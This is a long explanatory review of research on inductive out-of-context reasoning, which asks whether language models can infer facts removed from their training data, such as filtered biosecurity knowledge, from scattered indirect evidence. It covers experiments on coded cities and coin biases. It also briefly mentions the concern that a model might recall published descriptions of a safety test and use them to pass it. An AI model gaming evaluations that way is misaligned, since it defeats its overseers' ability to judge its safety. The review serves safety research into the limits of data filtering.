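# Inductive out-of-context reasoning: can language models infer censored facts from scattered training evidence?

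## The question and how it is tested

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and in doing so it learns facts, some of them dangerous, such as how to culture a pathogen. To keep models from learning these facts, developers have started removing documents that contain them before training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did the same for biological threats. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weights model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

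Even if a filter deleted every sentence that states some fact F from a model's training data, the data would still include textbooks, manuals and news reports that bear on F without mentioning it, each harmless by itself. Could a model put them together during training and learn F anyway? Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) posed this question in *Connecting the Dots*, with descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as their example of leftover evidence, and named the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning (inductive OOCR).

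Filtering real training data cannot settle whether models infer censored facts. The filter that Chen and colleagues built lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge towards chance, but the score stayed above it. The model may have inferred what it still knew, or it may just as easily have learned it from documents the filter missed. Researchers therefore use harmless invented facts, so that they can write all the evidence themselves and know that none of it states the answer.

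### Four terms from training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in building a language model. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a broad body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. These weights store whatever the model retains from the text.

Finetuning is further training of the same sort on a smaller, specific dataset. It can turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant or teach it a narrow task. Experimenters like it because they can write the whole dataset and then look for what changed in the model.

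During in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from examples the user puts in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The effect ends when the examples are removed.

Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the model can build on it, and a person can read it. Without chain of thought, the model has to get from the question to the start of its answer in one forward pass, a single run of computation through the network.

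### The definition, with one example

Treutlein and colleagues start from a latent fact *z*, one of a set *Z* of possible values. A function φ_T uses *z* to generate a dataset *D* of training documents *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, and another function, φ_E, uses the same *z* to generate test questions *Q*. The documents are only indirect observations of *z*. The questions differ from the documents in form and require skills and knowledge from pretraining, and a model can do well on them only if it has learned *z* from *D*. No document from *D* appears in the prompt during the test. A model that passes has performed inductive out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). The reasoning is out of context because the evidence was present only in training, and it is inductive because the conclusion rests on many documents together.

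In one example, the latent fact *z* is "City 50337 is Paris". To make a document, φ_T picks a known city, calculates its distance from Paris, and writes a question with its answer, for instance that the distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km. This narrows City 50337 to a circle on the globe. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. The documents therefore imply the fact only when combined. φ_E then writes a different kind of question. "What is City 50337?" is a reflection question, which asks for the latent fact itself. "What is a common food in City 50337?" is a downstream question. To answer it, the model must have identified the city and must also know something about French cooking, which it can only have learned in pretraining.

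The documents may also be random draws. If *z* is the bias of a coin and each document records one flip, a single "heads" provides almost no evidence about the bias, because a fair coin also lands heads half the time. The model can infer *z* only from the frequency of heads across the dataset.

The definition leaves open when the inference takes place. It might happen gradually, as finetuning changes the weights, or when the question is asked, if the model recalls several memorised distances and combines them in one forward pass. Evans (2026), a co-author of the 2024 paper, allows for both in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*. Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence that it happens gradually. They put up to 200 training documents into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and asked the same test questions without allowing chain of thought. On each of the five tasks, GPT-3.5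 did worse on average this way than after finetuning, and on three of them it essentially failed. A model that cannot infer the city from distances in its prompt is unlikely to infer it by recalling the same distances from memory, so the finetuned weights probably already encoded the city before the question was asked.

That is a decent argument but not a proof. Finetuning gave the models up to 32,000 relevant examples, compared with up to 200 in the prompt, although going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little or no difference. The researchers also picked tasks that would show OOCR and did not tune the prompts for in-context learning. In their preliminary runs, GPT-4 did better in context than GPT-3.5.

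### Memory, deduction and abduction

A model can reach a right answer in several ways. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question in German. The prompt may have told it to, or its training data may have contained that very prompt with a German answer. The model could also have combined two training documents, one saying that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and the other that Pangolin answers in German, when the prompt mentions only Latent AI. The output is identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing what was in the training data. Evans concedes that, for facts from pretraining, researchers often do not know whether a model has reasoned or memorised, and the best they can do is choose questions whose answers are unlikely to be written down anywhere. Invented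 names are a stronger remedy. No document had paired the string "City 50337" with Paris, so the model could not have memorised that answer.

The Pangolin case is a deduction, and so is the primer's main example, which asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers Camilo José Cela has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989. Both facts are stated outright in the training data, and only the step connecting them is missing.

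This difference matters for censoring a fact. A filter can block a deduction by deleting every statement of one of its premises. An induction from distances doesn't depend on any particular distance, so if any one, or any hundred, are deleted, the rest still identify the city. A censor would have to recognise that a table of distances reveals the city's identity.

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, is closer to induction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) give the example of a wet lawn, which rain could explain, but which a nearby sprinkler explains better on a dry day. They finetuned GPT-4o on about 300 questions and answers describing each of three invented chatbots, without any samples of the chatbots' replies. One was Pangolin, which was described as replying in German. When they then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which the assistant replied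 in German and asked for its name, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. GPT-4o failed the same test for the other two chatbots, one of which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers while the other uses words that begin with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed for all three.

Here the training data contains each hypothesis in full, and the model has to choose the one that fits what it observes. Imran and colleagues class the 2024 experiments as inductive because the model infers a common pattern from observations in the training data. The distinction is not sharp, since "Paris" could fairly be called the best explanation of a list of distances. In practice, the two cases differ in whether any training document linked the name to its description. Many did for Pangolin, but none did for City 50337.

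Researchers define out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) differently. Evans applies the term to any conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window. This includes mental arithmetic such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), which doesn't depend on any particular training document. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes the original idea as recalling specific facts from training when they are not in context, which hardly requires reasoning. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define it as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, "even those without a causal link", so false conclusions count as much as true ones. A result about OOCR may therefore have no bearing on whether models can infer censored facts. Inductive OOCR is relevant to that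 question because it is the only kind in which the fact itself is missing from the training data.

### What a fair test needs

The names must not hint at the facts the model has to infer. Treutlein and colleagues used random digits for cities, strings like "rkadzu" for functions and three-letter codes for coins. They drew new city and function names for each finetuning run. For the coins, they kept the codes but changed which coin had which bias, in case the model already associated certain letters with a bias. Even random strings can cause problems. When a function's name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of text Python prints for a function object, as though it had misread the task.

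The wording of the training documents also has to vary. Berglund and colleagues found this when their first attempts at the chatbot task failed. When the finetuning set repeated the same descriptions of the chatbots, accuracy was about 0%, below the 2% of a model with no finetuning. They then replaced a tenth of the repeats with paraphrases, keeping the dataset the same size, and the model clearly beat that 2%. A model that sees one sentence repeatedly can learn the sentence without learning its content in a usable form. Treutlein and colleagues therefore generated many phrasings of each kind of document, including 15 ways to report a coin flip. The test remains valid because the paraphrases add no new facts.

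The test questions must stay out of training. If a model had been trained on questions like "What is City X?", a right answer might show only that it had learned to match names to cities. In the 2024 experiments, the models trained on one narrow task, such as predicting distances, and never on a reflection question, with one exception. Combining two functions was too hard for the models without help, so the researchers trained them on such combinations for 8 of the 19 functions. They then tested 9 of the other 11, leaving out the two that return true or false instead of a number.

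On multiple-choice questions, a model may also tend to choose a particular letter, such as A, regardless of the answer it labels. To control for this in the city task, the researchers asked each five-option question in all 120 possible orders. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which can show a weak preference that a single right-or-wrong reply would hide.

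Then comes the matter of what to compare the score with. The obvious choice is the same model before finetuning, and for open questions it is a poor one. Ask an ordinary chat model what City 50337 is, and it will usually decline, quite properly, since it has never heard of the place. Its score is close to zero. Now finetune it on anything that makes it more willing to answer. It may begin to say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous, and it will beat the untrained model by a wide margin without having learned anything about City 50337. (With multiple-choice questions the untrained model can usually pick a letter, so there the comparison is a reasonable one, and Treutlein and colleagues use it for the cities.)

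They usually compare results with a shuffled baseline, which keeps the correct answer fixed and changes the name in the question. For example, if *f*₁ is the function x + 14, they measure how often the model answers "x + 14" when asked about *f*₁ and how often it gives that answer when asked about *f*₂, *f*₃ and the rest. They treat only the difference between these rates as evidence of learning.

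For 19 functions, *p*(*j* | *i*) is the probability that the model gives definition *j* when asked about name *i*, with the definitions numbered so that *i* is the right one for name *i*. The score is the average of *p*(*i* | *i*) over the 19 names. If the model always gives one of the 19 definitions, the probabilities for each name add up to 1, so the average of *p*(*j* | *i*) over all pairs of names and definitions is exactly 1/19, or about 5%, the value Treutlein and colleagues give for chance. Leaving out the correct pairs changes this average little. It is still 1/19 for a model that ignores the names, and it falls as a model learns, because probability moves from the wrong definitions to the right one. At a score of 60%, the other 40% is spread over 18 definitions, about 2% each.

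A model that answers "x + 14" to everything scores 100% on *f*₁, but its shuffled baseline for x + 14 is also 100%. It scores zero on the other 18 functions, so its average is 1/19, no better than chance. The baseline becomes easier to beat if the model sometimes produces irrelevant text instead of a definition, because the probabilities then add up to less than 1 and the baseline drops below 1/19.

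Beating the baseline shows only that the model connects the name with the right answer more often than with others. It may still be wrong most of the time. Treutlein and colleagues say their main interest was whether models can make such inferences at all.

Even when done properly, these experiments differ from the real case in one way. A model would have to infer a censored fact during pretraining, from evidence scattered among vast numbers of irrelevant documents, whereas the experiments finetune an already pretrained model on a dataset that contains little but evidence. Treutlein and colleagues think this difference could make the real case harder, though they add that the greater variety of pretraining text might help. Their results are therefore much better evidence of whether models can make such inferences than of how often they do so in practice.

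### Where the idea came from

The term "out-of-context" goes back to Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned a small model on questions and answers about famous people, with each person's name replaced by a random string. Separate documents stated which string stood for whom, so the model had to connect documents that never appeared together. They called this "out-of-context learning" to contrast it with in-context learning. Their main finding was that the model learned more from a source whose earlier statements had proved useful.

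One of their control groups already comes close to induction. For some strings, the training data never stated who the string referred to and only answered a few questions about that person. The model did better on further questions about these people than on questions about strings that weren't in the training data. It could do this without working out who they were, since knowing that somebody was a queen is enough to answer the question about gender.

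Berglund and colleagues borrowed the term "out-of-context" and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. They worried that a model might recall published descriptions of a safety test and use them to pass it. They define a model as reasoning out of context when a training document influences its answer to a prompt, even though the connection between the two is not obvious and takes real understanding to see. Their experiment with seven chatbots tested a simplified version of this risk. Larger models did better, but every fact the models needed was stated in the finetuning set.

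The 2024 paper removed the stated facts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that no single data point was now enough to determine *z*. Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks: Locations (identify a city from distances and compass directions), Coins (learn a coin's bias from single flips), Functions (state a function after seeing only inputs and outputs), Mixture of Functions (the same, but with two functions and no names) and Parity Learning (recover hidden zeros and ones from whether sums of them are odd or even). GPT-3.5 beat the baselines on all five, though often by small margins. GPT-4, tested on every task except Functions, generally did better.

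## A city inferred from distances

In the Locations task, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random codes such as City 50337. They finetuned GPT-3.5 ten times and GPT-4 five times, with new codes, comparison cities and phrasings for each run. The training examples covered only the distance and compass direction between a coded city and another city. The researchers then asked the models which cities the codes stood for, which countries those cities were in and what people ate there.

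### The training data

For each hidden city, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away. Closer cities would have made the task trivial, since a model that learns that City 50337 is 20 km from Versailles has little left to infer. The researchers drew the cities from GeoNames, a geographical database. To keep countries with many listed cities from dominating, they repeatedly picked a country at random and took its most populous unused city.

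Each hidden city has 5,000 training examples built from two questions about each of 500 cities, each asked in five phrasings. Another 45 examples compare the hidden city with the other four hidden cities and with itself, for a total of 5,045 per hidden city and 25,225 for all five. Each model trained on the examples once, in batches of 32, so finetuning updated its weights fewer than 800 times.

The distances are deliberately inexact. The researchers calculated the true distance along the Earth's surface, added a random amount between −200 and 200 km, converted about half of the results to miles, and rounded to the nearest hundred. In one example, the distance between Santiago and City 50337 is 11,800 km. Without the noise, an exact distance might have matched a figure the model had memorised in pretraining next to the name Paris.

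### Why the evidence is sufficient

Suppose City 50337 is Paris. Could somebody who had read all the examples carefully still mistake it for London, 344 km away?

Suppose a known city lies directly beyond Paris as seen from London, as N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, very nearly does. If it is *d* km from Paris, it is *d* + 344 km from London. The training example gives *d* + *u*, where the noise *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between −200 and 200. If the hidden city were London, the example could not give a distance below *d* + 144. London therefore remains possible only when *u* is at least 144, which has a probability of 56/400, or 14%, so this one distance rules out London 86% of the time.

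The 86% figure doesn't account for rounding. Rounding distances to the nearest 100 km can add as much as 50 km of error, which lowers the figure to about 74%. Rounding to the nearest 100 miles lowers it to about 66%.

Other cities are less useful. Moscow is about 2,490 km from Paris and 2,500 km from London, so its distance hardly helps to tell them apart. If a known city's distances from Paris and London differ by δ km, one example rules out London with probability δ/400 before rounding. If the known cities lay evenly in all directions, δ would average about 219 km and one example would rule out London 55% of the time. The probability that London was still possible would be about 2% after five examples and about 0.04% after ten.

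The dataset has 500 distances for each hidden city, enough for the noise to largely average out. A standard statistical fit would locate the city to within about 10 km, which is close enough to tell Paris from Versailles. The data therefore contain enough evidence to identify each city, so a finetuned model's errors must have another cause.

A person would solve the problem with circles on a globe. Training only adjusts a language model's weights to predict the next distance a little better, but that can be enough to produce a map, as Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* They invented 1,024 places in a square 100 km across and trained a very small language model, with half a billion weights, on the distances and bearings between pairs of them, without giving it any coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted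 the remaining distances with an average error of 0.11%. The researchers also trained a separate small network to work out a place's coordinates from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the place's name. This network was off by 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km when it used the activations of the model before training.

That model only had to answer more questions of the kind it was trained on. In the Locations task, the model also has to name the city from its position.

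### What the finetuned models answered

The researchers first tested the models on the training task, using known cities that they had left out of the training data. For cities at least 2,000 km away, GPT-3.5 had a median error of about 283 km and GPT-4 about 180 km. The models always got compass directions right.

GPT-3.5 was typically off by 283 km, which is most of the distance from Paris to London. The researchers compared its answers with the true distances, with no noise added, so a model that knew the hidden city's position and calculated correctly would be off only by rounding.

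Some of this error may be unrelated to the hidden city, since language models are imprecise even about distances between cities they know well. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) reconstructed a map of US cities from the distances a model gave between them. These rough distances still put the cities in approximately the right places, on average 347 km from their true positions, compared with 190 km for a map made from true distances and 1,440 km for one made from random distances.

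When Treutlein and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly which city a code stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. With five cities instead of 19 functions, the shuffled baseline can be no higher than 20%. A model that had learned the five names but not which code belonged to which could also average no more than 20%, so GPT-3.5 had clearly learned more than the names.

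GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on these questions. But the result does not carry over easily to every model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the task with Tokyo on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, finetuning all layers almost failed, and finetuning a single middle layer only partly worked.

The food questions were multiple choice. One about Paris offered boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and dishes from the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Germany. When the wrong options came from nearby countries, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 57% to the right food, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to list common foods for each country and kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country, so ignorance about food was unlikely to explain a wrong answer. The model could choose the right dish by inferring only that the coded city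 was in France, without identifying it as Paris.

### What the wrong options test

A five-option question can be easy or hard depending on the four wrong answers. The researchers used several sets for this reason.

| Wrong options | Example when the answer is Paris | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| The other hidden cities | São Paulo, Tokyo, New York, Lagos | Whether the model has matched each code to its own city |
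| Very populous cities | Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos, Istanbul | Whether the model simply prefers big cities |
| Capitals of nearby countries | Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin, London | How precisely the model has located the city |
| Large cities in the same country | Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse, Nice | Whether the model knows more than the country |
| The other codes | "Which of the following places is in France?" | Whether the model can get from a place to its code |

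The country questions used similar sets. If the options are a country and its neighbours, a model with no finetuning tends to choose the country in the middle, which is the right answer. The researchers therefore built the French question around Belgium, whose closest countries are the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. France is not in the middle of this group.

GPT-3.5 could pick out the right city even from nearby capitals and from other cities in the same country. The same-country questions may be easier than they look. A model that has worked out only that City 50337 is in France can still choose Paris over Toulouse because Paris is far more famous. Choosing between Paris and London is a better test of whether the model has located the city, since both are famous, and the researchers report that GPT-3.5 could tell them apart.

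### Distances to nearby cities

The models predicted distances much worse when the known city was less than 2,000 km from the hidden one. The researchers included the hidden city in this test, under its real name. A model that can identify City 50337 as Paris should easily predict its distance from Paris.

Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they were trained on. Apart from the few examples that compared a hidden city with itself, every distance in training was about 2,000 km or more. The finetuned models had learned where the cities were, but they had also learned to answer distance questions with large numbers, which interfered with their answers about nearby cities.

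A poor distance prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to identify a city, and a good one doesn't prove that it has succeeded. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the authors pointed out that, across the tasks, the models predicted examples like those in training much more reliably than they stated the latent fact.

### The pull towards famous cities

The researchers chose the five hidden cities because they are famous. When they hid Ankara instead, the finetuned GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby cities in Turkey. The models also had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France.

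GPT-3.5 could tell Paris from London but not Ankara from Istanbul, although the cities in each pair are about 350 km apart. By the calculation above, the distances should distinguish the cities in either pair equally well. The difference must come mainly from pretraining, where the data presumably contained much more about Istanbul than about Ankara.

In Bayesian terms, the model has a strong prior for Istanbul. But a prior alone can't explain the mistake. The rule for updating is

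odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if Ankara ÷ probability of the evidence if Istanbul).

Even if the odds start at a thousand to one for Istanbul, a single distance that would be impossible from Istanbul rules it out and leaves Ankara. GPT-3.5 evidently did not use the distances this decisively, and one likely reason is that its predictions are imprecise. If they are typically off by 283 km, a model that places the city at Istanbul will give a somewhat low probability, rather than zero, to a distance that is impossible from there, so switching its answer to Ankara would reduce the training loss very little. The researchers say only that a strong pretraining bias prevents the model from learning the right city.

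The bias seems to depend on how often a name occurs in the training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two open models' judgements of the popularity of people, places and other entities with how often those entities appeared in pretraining data. The judgements matched frequency in the data more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the models compared two entities at a time.

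Models newer than GPT-3.5 also lean towards famous answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and right answers fixed and changed only the wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65% right when the wrong options were chosen at random, 59% when they were all more famous than the right answer, and 67% when they were all less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. The effect is real but modest, and some smaller models showed no drop in accuracy, perhaps because a very famous wrong answer is sometimes easy to dismiss.

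Fame can also compete with numbers that a model has already learned, which is closer to the Ankara case. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two cities has more people, and separately asked for the populations. The models often chose the city that was smaller by their own figures, and would have been right more often had they followed those figures. They were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous one. The largest models relied on their figures more when the figures were accurate, but the smaller ones did not. All the models used their figures more when allowed to write out their reasoning, but out-of-context reasoning rules this out by definition.

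### What this means for obscure facts

The 56% applies to cities that GPT-3.5 was already inclined to name. Once it had roughly worked out that a code stood for somewhere in north-western Europe, it had only a few famous cities to choose from, including Paris. The same inclination would make it less likely to identify an obscure place correctly. The model missed even Ankara, a capital with more than five million people.

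A censored fact is likely to resemble Ankara more than Paris. If how famous a subject seems to a model depends on how often it is mentioned in pretraining, then deleting documents about the subject makes the model less likely to choose the right answer over better-known alternatives. Suppose a filter removes every description of a dangerous change to a standard laboratory method. The ordinary version remains in hundreds of textbooks, and a model that has picked up hints of the dangerous one may well settle on the ordinary one. Filtering could then prevent an inference even though the data still contained enough evidence for it.

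How reassuring this is depends on the alternatives to the censored fact. GPT-3.5 erred because a more famous city was close enough to roughly fit the distances. A censored fact with no well-known alternative may be easier to infer. Lehmann and colleagues' comparison of large and small models also suggests that the bias toward famous answers may weaken as models improve, although they tested facts from pretraining rather than facts a model had to infer.

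Inferring a fact is harder when it involves something new to the model. GPT-3.5 had already learned Paris's country, food and approximate position, so finetuning only had to connect a code to the city. Park (2026) tested the harder case in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. He trained small models from scratch on seven kinds of geometric question, including distances, angles and compass directions, about 5,075 real cities. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, by finetuning on one kind of question at a time.

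When Park trained the models on angles, they could also answer the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but training on distances only taught them to answer distance questions. Adding distances to another kind of question even gave worse results than training on the other kind alone. As far as Park could measure, the models did not place the new cities on the same internal map as the old ones.

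The Locations result may therefore be a special case, in which distances worked because the answer was already in the model. But Park's models were tiny and had learned only geometry. He also found that models trained with Atlantis in the data from the beginning placed it as accurately as any other city. A model that inferred a censored fact during pretraining would likewise have had the evidence from the beginning, so failures in finetuning may understate what models can infer during pretraining.

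### Does the system prompt give the answer away?

Every training example and test question in the Locations task came with the same system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message. The prompt describes a GPS company that "encodes cities around the world with a unique ID". The model is to act as the company's assistant, with access to a database of the codes and real names, and to answer questions about the cities truthfully.

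The prompt is identical for all five codes, so it does not tell the model which city any code stands for. It also cannot explain why GPT-3.5 named Paris more often for the right code than for the others. The gap between 56% and 20% has to come from the distances and directions.

But the prompt probably makes the task easier. In the notation of the formal definition, it gives the model the set *Z* of possible answers, so the model only has to find *z*. Without the prompt, City 50337 might be a fictional place, an airport or a made-up label, and a model could learn to predict its distances without connecting it to a real city. The prompt also makes the model more likely to answer a question that it would otherwise usually decline. These experiments can't show how much the prompt matters, because Treutlein and colleagues used it in all their Locations runs, in both training and testing.

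Whether real training data would contain a similar hint depends on how the developer censors it. If the developer blanks out names or steps within documents, the gaps show that something is missing and often what kind of thing it is, much as the prompt does for the codes. If the developer removes whole documents, as the filters at Anthropic and in *Deep Ignorance* did, the remaining text has no such gaps, and a model would have to infer the fact without any sign that something was missing.

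## Coin biases and hidden binary values

One training example in the Coins or Parity Learning task reveals far less than one in the Locations task, where a single distance narrows City 50337 to a ring on the globe. A model can succeed at Coins and Parity Learning only by combining many examples. Coins has no system prompt either. The closest thing to a hint is the code in each example, which imports a coin from an invented Python package called "casino_backend.coins" and flips it.

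### Learning from single flips

Treutlein and colleagues used four coins, named KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. In each finetuning run, two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 80% of the time in half of the runs and 70% of the time in the other half. In a typical example, the user's code flips KLS and prints the result, and the model has to predict whether the output is "H" or "T". Other examples report the flip indirectly, for instance by printing "success" if it matches a bet on heads.

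The researchers finetuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4 for four epochs on a dataset of 6,000 examples, 1,500 for each coin. Only 120 of the examples were distinct (15 phrasings, four coins, two outcomes), so the data conveyed a coin's bias only through how often each example occurred. If a coin had an 80% chance of heads, "H" followed a given piece of code four times as often as "T" did.

The datasets for a 0.7 coin and a 0.8 coin therefore contain the same sentences in different proportions, so a censor who read the documents one at a time would find none that revealed the bias.

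### How many flips separate 0.7 from 0.8

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and both are equally likely at the start. One "heads" multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%. One "tails" multiplies them by 0.2/0.3 and lowers it to 40%. After *n* flips with *H* heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 are

(8/7)^*H* × (2/3)^(*n* − *H*).

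The best guess is 0.8 whenever this number is above 1, which happens when heads make up more than about 75.2% of the flips.

With 122 flips, the rule is to guess 0.8 if there are at least 92 heads. A 0.7 coin averages 85.4 heads but reaches 92 about 11% of the time. A 0.8 coin averages 97.6 heads but falls short of 92 about 9% of the time, so the average error is just under 10%. Treutlein and colleagues computed these probabilities numerically and found that any rule needs at least 122 flips to be right at least 90% of the time, and 200 to be right at least 95% of the time.

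The normal approximation gives nearly the same answer. The number of heads has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.458√*n* for the 0.7 coin and 0.4√*n* for the 0.8 coin, and the two averages are 0.1*n* apart. For an error of 10% on each side, the cutoff has to lie 1.28 standard deviations from both averages, so

0.1*n* = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) × √*n*.

This gives √*n* ≈ 11 and *n* ≈ 121. For an error of 5%, 1.645 replaces 1.28 and *n* comes to about 199.

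Any model that reliably tells a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin must draw on more than a hundred training examples. The dataset has more than enough. Counting heads over 1,500 random flips of a coin would lead to the wrong choice between the two biases about three times in a million.

### What the models could report about the coins

Some test questions were about the direction of a coin's bias. The researchers asked whether KLS was more or less likely to land heads, and which of the four coins to use to get heads. They also had the model bet either 25 or 75 on heads, winning the stake if the coin landed heads and losing it otherwise. The expected gain is the stake times (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability of heads, so the model should bet 75 on a coin that favours heads and 25 on one that favours tails. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on these questions.

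It failed when asked whether a coin was biased at all. The score for this question compared how often the model called a biased coin biased with how often it called a fair coin biased, so a model that called every coin biased would gain nothing. GPT-4 did very well on this question and on those about the direction of the bias.

GPT-3.5's failure is odd, because when the finetuned models predicted flips, they gave heads and tails about equal probability for a fair coin and clearly unequal probabilities for a biased one. One possible explanation is that the direction of a bias is easier to learn by association. Training on KLS makes "H" more likely after the coin's name, and this alone might make the model favor the option that mentions landing "H". To call a coin fair, the model would have to recognize that neither side is more likely.

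The hardest questions were about the size of the bias. In one, the user has flipped KLS 100 times and the model has to say whether 70 or 80 heads is more likely. Every model preferred 80, including those trained on 0.7 coins, so accuracy was low. But the models trained on 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference alone to tell which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on.

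A model can be sensitive to the bias and still give the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on the 0.8 coin gives "80" a probability of 90%, while one trained on the 0.7 coin gives it 80%. The second model is wrong four times out of five, but the average probability of the right answer across the two models is (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%, compared with 50% if training had no effect on the answers.

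Luck is unlikely to explain the classification. Half of the models had trained on each bias. If training had made no difference, the four GPT-4 models with 0.8 coins would have had a 1 in 70 chance of showing the four strongest preferences. For GPT-3.5, the chance of finding a cutoff with at most two mistakes among 24 models would have been less than 1 in 7,000, even if the researchers had picked the cutoff after seeing the results. The models had clearly learned something about the size of the bias, but a user could not have detected it from one model's reply to a single question. The difference appeared only when many models' probabilities were compared.

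The researchers also asked the model for the probability of heads by having it write the Python class for KLS, which must include that number. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true value. The scores were again above the baseline but low, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on these questions about the size of the bias.

### Why the models exaggerated the bias

The scores were low partly because the models had learned the wrong probabilities. On the training questions, they assigned a probability of about 0.82 to an outcome whose true probability was 0.7, and about 0.97 to one whose true probability was 0.8.

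Ordinary training should not lead there. If a coin lands heads with probability *p* and the model predicts heads with probability *q*, its average loss per flip is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. For a coin with *p* = 0.8, the lowest possible loss is 0.50. A model that treats the coin as fair has a loss of 0.69, and one that predicts heads with probability 0.97 has a loss of 0.73, because the one flip in five that lands tails costs it so much. By the standard measure of training, then, the finetuned models predicted this coin worse than if they had learned nothing about it.

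Overfitting does not easily explain this, even though the models saw each example four times. The same prompt appeared with both answers, so the models could memorise only the proportion of each answer.

Treutlein and colleagues say they do not know the cause but suggest two possibilities. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model towards answers that people prefer. RLHF can make a model put nearly all its probability on its most likely answer, and some of that tendency may have carried over into the coin predictions. The other is OpenAI's finetuning service, whose inner workings the researchers could not inspect. It may include an undisclosed step that helps with ordinary tasks but distorts this one.

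There is good evidence that post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, can make it overconfident. According to the research review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), pretrained models' next-token probabilities usually match real frequencies, and post-training makes the match much worse. The review attributes this partly to the reward models used in RLHF, which stand in for human raters and often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

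Reinforcement learning does not have to make models poorly calibrated. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained language models to predict random yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. One common method, GRPO, made the predictions overconfident, while two others, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models. They traced the overconfidence to a single step in GRPO that rescales the rewards, and removing that step fixed it. So the effect on calibration may depend a good deal on which method OpenAI used and what it rewarded.

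*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support to the suspicion about the finetuning service. They finetuned 12 models from four families on prompts that ask for a random draw from a given mathematical distribution. In one version of the training, the models saw only sampled outcomes, much as in Coins. Their draws then followed the requested distributions much better, even for kinds of distribution they had not trained on, so finetuning on random samples evidently need not produce an overshoot. The comparison is loose, though, because those prompts specify the distribution, whereas in Coins the model had to infer it.

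One could test this directly, with little compute, by running Coins on an open model before and after its post-training, using a finetuning procedure whose every step is known. If only the post-trained version overshot, the first explanation would seem right. If neither did, OpenAI's service would seem the more likely cause.

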